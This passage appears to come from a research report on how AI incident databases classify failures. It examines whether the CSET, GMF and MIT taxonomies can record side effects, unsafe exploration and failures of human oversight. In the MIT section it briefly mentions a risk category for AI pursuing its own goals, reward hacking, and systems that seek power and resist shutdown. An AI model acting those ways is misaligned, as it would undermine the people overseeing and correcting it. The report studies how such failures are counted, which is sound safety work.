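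After two CSET annotators classify an incident, colleagues review their answers, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Double annotation should catch careless errors and reveal vague definitions, but it can't make up for a missing code. Even if both annotators recognise unsafe exploration, they have no field in which to record it.

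### A link to the AI, but not a cause

The direct link is the part of the framework closest to a cause. It requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave the manner of the AI's involvement undefined, noting that harm may follow from a fault in the system, deliberate misuse, an operator's mistake, or a system that works exactly as intended. An annotator answers "yes" to the question about the link in all four cases, so a side effect and a broken sensor receive the same answer.

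The test can even exclude incidents involving oversight failures. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase rule that this was not an AI harm because the train's AI functions played no part in the crash. That is sensible if the purpose is to study harm from AI, but it means that a failure by the people responsible for stopping a machine counts only if the AI's behaviour contributed to the harm.

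The other transport example in the framework is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Hoffmann and Frase consider this an AI harm because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, instead gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency.

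These accounts are compatible. Hoffmann and Frase only had to show that the AI's behaviour was one link in the chain of events leading to the crash, and it was. An annotator using CSETv1 also has to establish only that, so there is no separate field for the cause that the crash investigators put first. The first code set at least offered "assurance", though the term is ambiguous. The old classifications have survived, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page lists both CSET code sets as applied to this crash. But they are easy to overlook because the database no longer includes CSETv0 in its list of applied taxonomies.

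### The nearest fields in CSETv1

CSET documented its fields in an annotation guide dated 25 July 2023, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists them with their definitions. They include the date and place, the sector, the numbers of dead and injured, the kind of data the system used and whether a child was involved. The field "Causative factors within AI system" is gone, and no other field has replaced it, although several come close to one of the three problems.

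The autonomy level field comes closest to recording oversight. Hoffmann and Frase hoped that its three levels would help people understand the pitfalls of keeping a human in the loop. But the levels show only whether a human had a chance to intervene, not what the human then did. "No simultaneous human oversight" is the correct level both for a system that never needed a watcher and for one that a company should have assigned someone to watch but didn't.

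**Four questions about tests** come closest to covering exploration. Annotators record whether the incident happened during a test or demonstration, with separate questions for tests by developers and by users, and for controlled and operational conditions. Learning systems do much of their experimenting before release, so an accident caused by exploration might well receive a "yes" here. But most tests involve no exploration. When an engineer test-drives a finished car around a track, for example, the car learns nothing from the drive. A system that keeps learning after its release can also explore unsafely outside any test.

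CSET had another purpose for these questions, which are among eight that annotators use to judge whether harm could be expected in a setting. According to the AI Incident Database, a test on an isolated computer exposes fewer people to danger than one on a public road. The definition for developers' tests in operational conditions also contains a contradiction. Its instructions are to answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions and, a few sentences later, to answer "no" in the same case. Annotators presumably followed the question's title, but anyone who uses the answers to look for exploration should know about the contradiction.

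A better search would combine the test questions with the free-text field for AI tools and methods, whose suggested entries include "reinforcement learning" and "continuous learning". An incident with one of these entries and a "yes" for a test would at least be worth rereading. But according to the field's instructions, annotators will probably lack the information to complete it and should then enter "unclear".

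The **Atypical conditions** field records anything abnormal about the circumstances in which the system was operating. It keeps part of what CSETv0 called robustness, since an annotator can mention the low sun that blinded the car. According to its definition, the field "is most often blank". A blank could mean that conditions were normal or that the reports did not describe them, so even a complete count of the entries would be weak evidence of how often unusual conditions cause accidents. It would be even weaker evidence about exploration, which can go wrong in normal conditions.

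The **Intent** field separates intended from unintended harm only for AI designed to do harm, the systems to which the classic side-effect problem applies least. Annotators record whether developers or deployers meant the AI to perform the harm and, if it was designed to do harm, whether it caused the expected harm or a different one. If a weapon hits a bystander instead of its target, annotators can therefore record that the damage was unintended. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase was not designed to do harm, so annotators record only that, and the accident is recorded the same way as a misread sensor or a programming error.

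**Notes** are the last place a cause could be recorded. CSETv1 has several free-text fields in which annotators can explain their answers, and one for describing the AI system. An annotator could write there that the safety driver was looking at a phone or that the robot's objective ignored bystanders. A researcher could search the notes for such remarks, much as Ledford searched the reports for harm to workers. The number of cases found would be only a lower bound, because no instruction requires annotators to comment on causes, and two annotators who noticed the same thing might not both write it down.

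### Why CSET chose to code harm

Hoffmann and Frase do not say why CSET dropped the field for causes, but they explain at length why it concentrated on harm. Databases define and code harm differently, so their data are hard to combine. A shared structure would let an analyst compare them or at least see where they differ. Tangible harm is a good basis for that structure because a third party can verify it. People are less likely to disagree about a broken arm than about whether a misdirected camera harmed a football crowd.

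The press reports behind the AIID are also better suited to recording harm than causes, because they lack technical detail. In the recording formula, *d*ₖ is much higher for harms. CSET therefore stopped recording causes, which its coders often had to guess, and focused on details of harm that they could usually find.

The AI Incident Database described the first code set as a way to inform policymakers of impacts. For the second, CSET chose three kinds of intangible harm partly because they were fairly common in the database and of current interest to people working on AI policy. It also thought annotators could judge them with enough certainty.

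Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase, add that CSET designed the code set to reduce disagreement between annotators. The questions about the setting helped by directing annotators to the same details, but some disagreement remained, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to each case.

The change lets readers separate an injury from a near miss, and a near miss from a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. They can also compare all the coded incidents with those that meet CSET's definition of an AI harm, and the difference is often large. In the AI Incident Database's published tallies, arts, entertainment and recreation falls from 35 incidents to 19 under the definition, while transportation and storage falls from 28 to 21. Entertainment therefore has more coded incidents than transportation but fewer that meet the definition. The first code set could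 not show this difference because it had no separate test for AI harm.

The case for removing the causes altogether is weaker. The lack of technical detail justifies many answers of "unclear", but CSETv0's coders had still named at least one cause in as many as 78 of 100 incidents. Some of those answers were probably guesses, and the definitions were loose, but CSET could have tightened the definitions, asked annotators how confident they were, or made the field optional. CSETv1 allows for uncertainty elsewhere by permitting "maybe" as an answer to many questions. Hoffmann and Frase themselves call it critical to understand the mechanisms that contribute to harm. They also encourage other organisations to add fields, so the framework is compatible with a field for causes, although CSET didn't include one in the version it applied to the AIID.

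If its coders used the codes as expected, CSETv0 could show that there were at most 45 recognised side effects in 100 incidents. CSETv1's tallies set no such limit, so anywhere from none to all of the incidents it covers could be side effects.

### How many incidents CSET coded

Sources give three different counts of the incidents annotated with CSETv1. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 in the AIID. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, wrote that CSET had annotated "more than 200". CSET created a GitHub repository in 2023 and later stated there that it had annotated "nearly 300" between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped annotating.

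The first two numbers agree. The third is harder to explain. Later annotation can't account for the difference, because Paeth and colleagues released their paper in September 2024, three months after the annotation work had ended. CSET's total most likely includes incidents that annotators had worked on but that had not passed through review into the public database. The published charts are consistent with this. Their sector tallies add up to 268, and since an incident can belong to several sectors, the number of incidents is probably well below that. For anyone who uses the public classifications, 214 is the safer figure.

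The AIID's incident numbers had passed 1,600 by July 2026, so about one incident in eight has a CSETv1 classification, and those added after June 2024 generally have none. CSET also did not choose its incidents at random, and Hoffmann acknowledges that they were not representative of the database even at the time. To check a later list of harm mechanisms, Hoffmann drew a new random sample of 200 incidents. That list does include failures of human oversight.

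## Open tags in the Goals, Methods and Failures code set, and how new codes are admitted

Unlike CSETv1, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) has a field for technical causes. Coders can create a new tag when no existing one describes a technical failure, so in principle GMF can record any technical failure. A single coder could add a tag for side effects or unsafe exploration, but none of the most common tags names either problem, or oversight failure.

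### From a system's goal to the cause of its failure

Press reports nearly always reveal what an AI system was for, often give some idea of how it worked, and seldom explain why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF so that coders start from what they know and infer the rest. Their worked example is an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them". The coding has five steps:

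1. The coder identifies the system's goal, in this case "translation".
2. The coder retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal. One involved gender bias in Google Translate, and another a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. Using the reports, the earlier incidents and technical knowledge, the coder infers the system's methods. Here they are "neural network" and "distributional learning", which means learning from the patterns in which words occur.
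4. The coder searches the earlier incidents again, this time by method.
5. The coder infers the technical causes of the failure, here "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

Coders mark each tag "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They also link it to a passage in a report, which readers can check, and can add a comment explaining their reasoning. In the Facebook example, the tag for limited training data is supported by a passage saying that Arabic has many dialects and is particularly hard for machines to translate.

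Anyone studying oversight would also want to know whether a person who could read Arabic had checked the post before the arrest. Both failure tags in the example concern the translation model, so neither would record the answer.

### The pilot

For the pilot, researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise in machine learning or AI safety coded 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failure causes. GMF lets coders record more than one cause per incident, so if a model is biased and its developers can't diagnose the bias because the model is opaque, coders can record both the bias and the opacity.

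In the pilot, 51.32% of tags were "potential". That figure includes goals, which coders nearly always know. If every goal tag was "known", about 61% of the method and cause tags were "potential". Even a "known" cause is a coder's confident judgment from public reports, not an investigator's finding from examining the system.

### What the leading tags cover

The AI Incident Database lists the five most common tags in each field, and these are the ones for technical failures:

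| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these eight tags names side effects, exploration or oversight. But the comparison covers only the most common tags, so a rarer tag may name one of them. A "side effects" tag, for example, could have up to 36 known and 15 potential cases and still not appear on either list.

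Five of the eight tags concern a model's data or how well it learned from them. In a generalization failure, for instance, a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, while an underfitted model has not even learned the training examples properly. None of these five tags would fit if a cleaning robot learned perfectly from excellent data but still broke a vase because its objective did not penalize breaking things.

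"Lack of transparency" is the closest of the eight to oversight, but like CSETv0's "assurance" it also covers systems that are merely opaque.

Unsafe exploration may be missing because coders saw little of it. Reinforcement learning is not among the five most common tags for either known or potential technologies. The most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74 incidents, and the most common goal is autonomous driving, with 37. If few of the coded systems learned by trial and error, coders had few chances to notice dangerous experiments. This doesn't explain why side effects are also missing, since any system with an incomplete objective can cause them.

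The ranking of the tags also depends on whether it counts potential failures as well as known ones. Distributional bias ranks fourth among known failures. If no incident has the same tag in both fields, adding potential failures brings it to 64 incidents and second place, behind generalization failure with 92. No other tag can have more than 62. Anyone who quotes a GMF ranking should therefore state whether it includes potential failures.

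The tallies also appear to be out of date. A 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database's French GMF page has the same figures as the English page in 2026, although the database kept growing. If the number of coded incidents is still the 188 that Paeth and colleagues counted in 2024, GMF covers about 12% of the incident numbers issued by July 2026, roughly the same share as in the pilot. By contrast, *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a newer registry that requires fields for the mechanism of each failure.

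### Why coders may never create the missing tag

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes, meaning faults in a system's methods or implementation. Paeth and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database also includes incidents in which AI caused harm without any technical fault, such as malicious deepfakes. A safety driver watching a phone instead of the road isn't a technical fault either, so a coder who follows the definition will leave the driver out.

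GMF's scope is not entirely settled. The AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies describes it as covering "technological and process factors", and poor supervision could well be a process factor. Pittaras and McGregor, who coded from the viewpoint of machine learning engineers, planned to add other perspectives, including human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Paeth and colleagues mention continuing discussion about how to identify non-technical causes.

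Earlier tags also influence later ones, as GMF's designers intended. Pittaras and McGregor call past incidents a source of "informative priors", or reasonable starting expectations. When a report has almost no technical detail, the known weaknesses of similar systems are a sensible guide. But if nobody has yet tagged a side effect, the search will not suggest one. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, and coders have tagged the three most similar incidents "generalization failure". The next coder may well choose that tag again, making it more prominent for the one after. Everyone who coded in the pilot saw earlier tags, so there was no comparison group and the strength of this effect is unknown.

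Creating a tag also takes time. Pittaras and McGregor report an average of 20 to 30 minutes per incident when coders had to develop new tags, but about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable tags existed. Some of this difference may arise because unfamiliar incidents are harder to code anyway. Still, a coder with a long queue has a good reason to accept an existing tag that roughly fits. Coding 1,400 incidents, about as many as GMF has yet to cover, would take about 470 to 700 hours at the slower pace and about 70 to 120 at the faster one. Pittaras and McGregor expected coding to speed up as the list matured, but adding a new tag would then take even longer relative to using an existing one.

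Their rules for writing tags also favour broad categories. A tag has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30, and should be general enough to apply widely, such as "clustering" instead of the name of one clustering method. This limits scattering, because coders are less likely to file the same failure under several narrow tags, but it makes absorption more likely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", which may be correct but doesn't show whether the chatbot learned the remarks from its original training data or from users after release, or whether anyone was monitoring it.

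The developer could often answer such questions. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that developers or deployers had responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since the AIID began asking them to. Without a response, a coder must usually find support for a tag in a press report, which is especially hard for side effects. The "potential" label, which has no equivalent in CSETv1, helps because a coder could tag a probable side effect after considering the robot's task and the damage it did.

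Even if a coder creates the tag, its count may be too low. If coders add "side effect" after finishing 120 of the 188 incidents, the tag can appear only among the other 68 unless someone rereads the first 120. If one incident in ten involves a side effect and coders recognise every one, they will count about seven instead of 19. With a closed list, coders can at least consider every code for every incident. The lack of a GMF tag is therefore weaker evidence that a problem did not occur than an observed zero would be, though it is not a structural zero, because a coder could have created the tag.

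These gaps affect the AIID's "Risk Checklists" as well as statistics. In 2024 GMF supplied the data for the checklists, which let users look up past incidents by a system's possible goals, methods and failures. A developer could not use them to find past side effects if no coder had tagged any.

### Requirements for a new code set

A safety researcher who found GMF unsuitable could propose a separate code set. In 2021 McGregor invited readers to write their own taxonomies, partly to help correct biases in the data. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* is much more formal. It is dated 30 May 2025 and bears the initials of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the database. The policy appears on a test version of the database's website, but the live site's menus do not link to it, so editors may not apply it exactly as written. It covers whole new code sets, so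 a coder who adds one tag to GMF doesn't have to satisfy it.

Under the policy, the categories in a new code set should "map meaningfully to existing AIID incidents or hazards". There should be enough of them to be useful without making the set unwieldy, and their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. The policy also favours code sets that their authors have already applied across the relevant incidents and will keep applying to new ones.

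The mapping requirement keeps out a code for a failure only if the database has no example of that failure or the reports are too vague to reveal one. A hazard is enough, so the failure need not have hurt anyone. Nobody needs to have coded it before, because a proposer could reread the reports, as Ledford did for harm to workers, and present the matching incidents.

Both conditions could apply to unsafe exploration, since much of it probably happens in testing, which the AIID mostly leaves out. A code for dangerous experiments might therefore have no incidents to apply to until an experiment caused harm in public, but having the code already would help people recognise the first cases.

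The limit on the number of codes creates a different problem, because someone who has to shorten a list will probably merge the rarest codes into broader ones, like those in CSETv0's cause field.

The policy's section on neutrality is a further obstacle to a code for oversight failure, because categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". A code for people who did not stop a system in time can easily sound like blame, but careful wording would probably solve this. For example, "No intervention before harm" describes what happened without implying that the operator was negligent, and it would also cover an operator who had no working stop button.

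### Are the requirements reasonable?

CSET's annotators sometimes disagreed even when using the more detailed questions of CSETv1, which is a strong reason to define codes clearly. Open tags may make agreement harder, because coders can differ over the words as well as the facts. Pittaras and McGregor published no measure of agreement from their pilot, and they take strong disagreement as a sign that the system and its failure are hard to diagnose. That may often be true, but vague tags would also produce such disagreement.

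Shared categories also let people compare incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), definitions and taxonomies standardise which events people recognise as incidents and how they categorise them. Incidents would be much harder to compare if a database accepted every proposed code set, particularly if several sets used the same word differently. Under its policy, the AIID therefore discourages substantial duplication and prefers categories that correspond to those in other major taxonomies.

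Another argument against rarely needed codes is that most of the cases recorded under them may be mistakes. Suppose that 1,600 incidents include four cases of unsafe exploration. If coders recognise all four but wrongly apply the code to 1% of the others, they will record 20 cases, of which 16 are mistakes. A list with dozens of such codes would produce dozens of misleading tallies, and coders would have to consider every code for every incident.

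But a second reader can correct most of these mistakes by checking only the incidents that received the code. At GMF's faster pace, checking 20 incidents would take 60 to 100 minutes. Without the code, someone looking for the four cases would have to go through all 1,600 incidents, which would take at least 80 hours. An empty category is also useful if coders have looked for cases, because it then records that they found none.

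The requirement for clear definitions therefore seems well justified, but the mapping requirement is too strict for failures that researchers have demonstrated in experiments. Leike and colleagues' box-pushing agent is a precise example of a side effect. Editors could admit a provisional code based on such an example and review it after coders had applied it to a few hundred incidents.

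## The MIT code set: relevant codes that are almost unused

The third code set on the AI Incident Database (AIID) already has several codes that could cover an oversight failure, and one whose definition mentions reward hacking. A language model has applied this code set to about five times as many incidents as CSET or the GMF coders coded, but it has hardly ever chosen the relevant codes.

### A catalogue of risks, reused for incidents

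The MIT code set began as a way to sort literature on AI risk. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published lists of AI risks and copied the entries into one database, which held 1,612 risks from 65 lists by March 2025. They sorted the risks with an existing classification and changed its categories whenever a risk didn't fit. This produced two taxonomies, because broad causes and specific hazards did not fit in one list.

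The *causal taxonomy* has three fields. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, intent records whether the outcome was expected, and timing records whether the risk occurred before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" value.

The *domain taxonomy* has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity (1), privacy and security (2), misinformation (3), malicious actors and misuse (4), human-computer interaction (5), socioeconomic and environmental harms (6), and AI system safety, failures and limitations (7). These divide into 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database defines 23 of them, omitting 7.6, "multi-agent risks", so the count for 7.6 in that database can only be zero.

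The domain taxonomy mixes harms with causes and uses of AI, although *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats it as a classification of harms and the causal taxonomy as a classification of why incidents happen. "Unfair discrimination" is a harm, "fraud" is something people do with AI, and "lack of capability or robustness" is a cause. All three are possible answers to the same question, so whoever classifies an incident has to choose between a cause and the harm it produced.

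### Two calls to a language model

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the tool that assigns the codes. It sends two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models:

1. The model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and identifies the harms. It then assigns a domain, a subdomain and the causal codes.
2. In a separate call, the model rates the severity of each harm on a scale based on CSET's harm types. It sees only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

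The tool stores a short justification for each decision and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes the results as interactive charts in its AI Incident Tracker.

Automation solves one of GMF's problems, because the model can go back through every old incident when someone adds a code, which a team of volunteers is unlikely to do. But in the first call, the model looks for harms before it picks a domain, and this could favour domains that describe harms over those that describe causes. Mylius reports no test of this.

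### Where the three problems could go

**Side effects** have no code. The nearest is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that worked in training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Read literally, the definition also covers a cleaning robot that breaks a vase against its user's wishes, but that robot was pursuing the goal it had been given, not one of its own. The longer description by Slattery and colleagues is mostly about systems that might rival human intelligence, seek power and resist being shut down, so coders would more likely record the broken vase under 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness".

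The intent field's "unintentional" value comes closer to describing side effects, because it means an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. But it covers 560 of the incidents on the AIID's page, and it also fits a model that became biased through poor training data. Some side effects wouldn't receive it because they are predictable. For example, the lorries that a navigation app sends through a village would count as "intentional" if the app's developers could expect them.

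**Oversight failures** could go under at least four codes in three domains:

| Code | An oversight failure it might cover | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | An operator trusts a system too much to watch it | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | An organisation hands over a decision and keeps no way to reverse it | People losing the habit of thinking for themselves |
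| 6.5 Governance failure | A regulator has no means of inspecting a system | Unclear liability, outdated copyright law |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Staff can't find an error because the system is opaque | Mistrust, difficulty enforcing rules |

A system that resisted being switched off would belong under 7.1 instead. None of these codes is specifically for oversight failure, so such cases are likely to be spread across several of them.

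**Unsafe exploration** has no domain code, only the timing value "pre-deployment". Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users rather than just by developers, so a robot's experiments in a laboratory would count as pre-deployment, as would any other accident in development. A system that keeps experimenting after its release would be coded "post-deployment", as would nearly everything else.

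### Eight, 40 and 22

The AI Incident Database gives tallies for 988 incidents, about three fifths of the incident numbers issued by July 2026. The counts for entity, intent and timing each add up to 988, so every incident has one answer in each of these fields. For domains and subdomains, the database lists only the five most common values, so the rest have to be worked out by subtraction.

| Group | Calculation | Incidents | Share of 988 |
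|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 7, apart from 7.3 | 261 − 253 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Domains 5 and 6 together | 988 − 948 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Pre-deployment | Listed | 22 | 2.2% |

The first two rows are based on the assumptions that each incident has one domain and that every incident under 7.3 is also under domain 7. If both are true, 7.1 and 7.4 have at most eight incidents between them, and some of those eight may instead be under the codes for dangerous capabilities or the welfare of AI systems. The 40 incidents are spread over eight subdomains, which include overreliance, job losses and environmental damage.

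Together, the groups that contain the four oversight codes hold 48 of the 988 incidents, just under 5%, so the model assigned an oversight code to at most 48 incidents. The number that involved failed oversight could be higher, because the model may have put any number of those incidents under 7.3 or in another domain.

The proportions in the literature are very different from those in the coded incidents. In the repository, 7.1 accounts for 7% of risks and 7.3 for 9%, so researchers write about misaligned goals nearly as often as about unreliable systems. Among the incidents, 7.3 is at least 31 times as common as 7.1. Some of the events feared under 7.1 may not have happened yet, and it is seldom possible to tell from a press report what goal a system was pursuing. Pre-deployment risks make up 13% of the repository but 2% of the incidents, most likely because the AIID has a presumption against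 including errors that never leave testing.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found similarly low counts in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, which used a different language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to classify the descriptions of the 869 incidents in the database in January 2025. They ran each classification three times and kept categories that appeared at least twice. Subdomains 7.1 and 7.4 each came to less than 1%, domain 5 to 2% and domain 6 to 4%. The low counts are therefore not specific to Claude. But GPT-4o used the same definitions, and the seven domain shares add up to 100%, which suggests that it also assigned one domain per incident. If the form itself leaves some failures unrecorded, it would have done so with both models.

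The two classifiers agree less on how many incidents belong in the small domains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* shows no more than three domain 6 incidents in any year, or at most 33 from 2015 to 2025. Rao and colleagues found 4%, or about 35 incidents, in a smaller database. The two totals could be close only if the *Timeline* had three incidents in nearly every year.

### How one answer favours the broad code

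Suppose a self-driving shuttle fails to recognise a cyclist, and the attendant, who has come to trust the shuttle, looks up too late. Code 7.3 describes the shuttle's part in the accident and 5.1 describes the attendant's, but the model has to pick one. Code 7.3 covers any system that doesn't perform reliably under varying conditions, which is true of almost anything that malfunctions. The model will therefore usually pick 7.3 over the narrower 5.1 unless the reports focus on the attendant.

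A small number of such cases would distort the tallies. If an attendant or operator also failed to step in during one tenth of the 253 incidents under 7.3, the domain and subdomain tallies would leave out about 25 oversight failures, three times the number of incidents in all the other subdomains of domain 7 combined.

Relevant cases also get coded under other domains. When a lawyer files a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot invented, "false or misleading information" (3.1) fits the incident. But that code doesn't record the lawyer's failure to check the citations, which is clearly overreliance.

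Rao and colleagues saw this kind of overlap when they tested their model on the repository's risks, which people had already coded by hand. The model chose the same domain 83% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, they concluded that many weren't really errors, because the categories are not mutually exclusive. One entry described an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators never intended. The hand coders put it under domain 7, and the model put it under misuse. Both choices are defensible, but the entry is counted under only one of them.

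The tracker assigns each incident to only one domain, but it can count an incident under several types of harm, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 types for every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) proposes, as future work, having the model score the relevance of all seven domains instead of selecting one.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when an incident can receive several codes. It grouped news reports, mostly in Chinese and English, into 54,386 incidents and let a model assign more than one MIT domain to each. "Lack of capability or robustness" was still the most common subdomain, at 19.8%. None of the codes for oversight or misaligned goals was among the six most common, so none can have exceeded the 5.9% of the sixth. The single-answer rule is therefore probably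 not the whole explanation for the low counts. The comparison is loose, though, because the news sources differ from the AIID's, and these codes could be far more common than in the AIID's tallies and still not exceed 5.9%.

A more direct solution is to ask about each failure separately, as Mengesha and colleagues do with their incident-matching script. A question such as "Did a person who was supposed to intervene fail to do so?" can then be answered without choosing between that failure and another. They compared the script with a panel of people on two questions. For incidents that matched both parts of a question, the script's results fell within the range of disagreement among the panel members.

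### From 18 incidents to eight

An older copy of the AI Incident Database's MIT page, stored in 2025, has different tallies:

| Code | 2025 copy | Current page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 7 | 270 | 261 | −9 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 252 | 253 | +1 |
| Rest of domain 7 | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| Domain 4 (misuse) | 157 | 283 | +126 |
| Five most common domains together | 789 | 948 | +159 |

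New incidents can only raise a count, so at least ten incidents must have dropped out of the rest of domain 7, either because the model recoded them or because they left the data. Recoding is more likely, because Mylius was still revising the method and his tool called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the model would have changed with each release. The earlier run may also have sometimes paired domain 7 with a subdomain from another domain, in which case some of the 18 were never under 7.1, 7.2, 7.4 or 7.5.

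The tallies don't show where the ten incidents went. Some may have moved to 7.3, but its total wouldn't reveal this if other incidents left at the same time. A change of ten is trivial for a code with 253 incidents, but it removed more than half of this small group. A plot of these codes over time would have appeared to show a steep fall in misaligned or opaque systems, though probably only the classifier had changed.

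Percentages can also mislead because a surge in one kind of incident, such as deepfake scams, shrinks every other category's share, even if those other failures happen as often as before. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, which covers a larger set of incidents, puts misuse at 426 incidents, or 35%, and domain 7 at 22%. That implies about 1,200 incidents in total and roughly 270 in domain 7, hardly more than in the smaller set. In the Initiative's *incident timeline*, the share of "lack of capability or robustness" likewise fell from 2021 to 2025, while the share of fraud and scams rose every year.

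### How often is the classifier right?

The best-known error figure for the tool concerns severity. Mylius estimated from spot-checks in 2025 that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. This figure is of little use for estimating errors in subdomain codes, because the model rates severity in a separate call and could rate an injury correctly while misidentifying what led to it. Severity is also an ordered scale, on which a small error is still close to the right answer, whereas subdomains have no order, so an incident coded 7.3 instead of 5.1 is simply misclassified.

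In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative, citing a forthcoming article, made the broader claim that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But the tracker's home page, the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still has a notice that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The claim is probably based on the pilot in the June 2026 update, whose results are consistent with it.

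For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then resolved their disagreements to produce a consensus. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models with that consensus. All eight comfortably exceeded the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, and most were close to it on domains. On subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about ten percentage points, or one incident out of ten, which the Initiative rightly regards as noise.

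The good results are also uncertain. Even a model that got all ten incidents right could have a true error rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample had one incident from each domain and a second from each of the three most common, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains never came up as the consensus answer. Only two incidents came from domain 7, so the pilot tested at most two of its six subdomains and may not have included any example of 7.1 or 7.4.

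Matching human agreement is also a modest achievement where people don't agree much. The two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

RiskNet offers a better test of rare codes, though of other models. Zhang and colleagues had two experts label each of 2,285 incidents, with a third settling disagreements, and kept a fifth of the incidents for testing. They scored models with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Their chosen model was clearly worse at rare codes. It scored 0.58 when all the subdomain decisions were pooled, so that common codes dominated, but 0.37 when scores were averaged over subdomains, so that each code counted equally.

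Timing is a clearer example, and it bears directly on exploration. The same model classified timing correctly 94% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.34. If that score weights "pre-deployment", "post-deployment" and "other" equally, a model that always answered "post-deployment" would score about 0.32. A model can therefore be highly accurate on this field while being almost unable to recognise pre-deployment cases. The tracker's model may be much better at this, but an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show whether it is.

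### What a rarely used code can still tell

Despite all this, a count of at most eight for 7.1 is more informative than the structural zero for side effects, because the model had the code available for every incident and hardly ever assigned it. How much we can infer from the count depends on *c*ₖ, the model's chance of coding a case that the reports describe. If that chance were one in ten, eight correctly coded incidents would mean about 80 in the reports, which would be a common failure. Nobody has published a value of *c*ₖ for 7.1, but someone could measure it.

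The broad code 7.3, with 253 incidents, is the most likely to include cases that fit other codes. A researcher could draw 100 of these incidents at random and reread the reports for one failure, such as an operator who didn't intervene. If six or more of the 253 reports described that failure, and the researcher recognised every case in the sample, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. Finding a few would give a rough estimate of how many there are among all 253.

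The tool's stored justifications would speed up this work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident view* might too, since it adds a list of possible causes that the model has identified for each incident. An operator's inattention could appear in that list even when the subdomain is 7.3. The same sample would also work for side effects, but the researcher would have to define them because the code set doesn't.

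## Three incidents coded under each scheme

The examples below are three early records in the AI Incident Database (AIID), each coded under all four code sets. They cover scheduling software at Starbucks (the nearest of the three to a side effect), the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 (an oversight failure), and Microsoft's chatbot Tay (the nearest to unsafe exploration). Each incident's page lists all four code sets as applied but shows only some of the values. A code described below as "likely" isn't shown on the page and is this report's own coding, based on the published definitions.

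### Starbucks: shifts that followed the customers

In 2014 the *New York Times* described the working life of Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego. Scheduling software from Kronos set her shifts to match the number of customers it predicted. The software therefore also determined "what groceries I'll be able to buy this month", as she put it in a passage quoted on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 10* page. According to Hoffmann, schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied widely.

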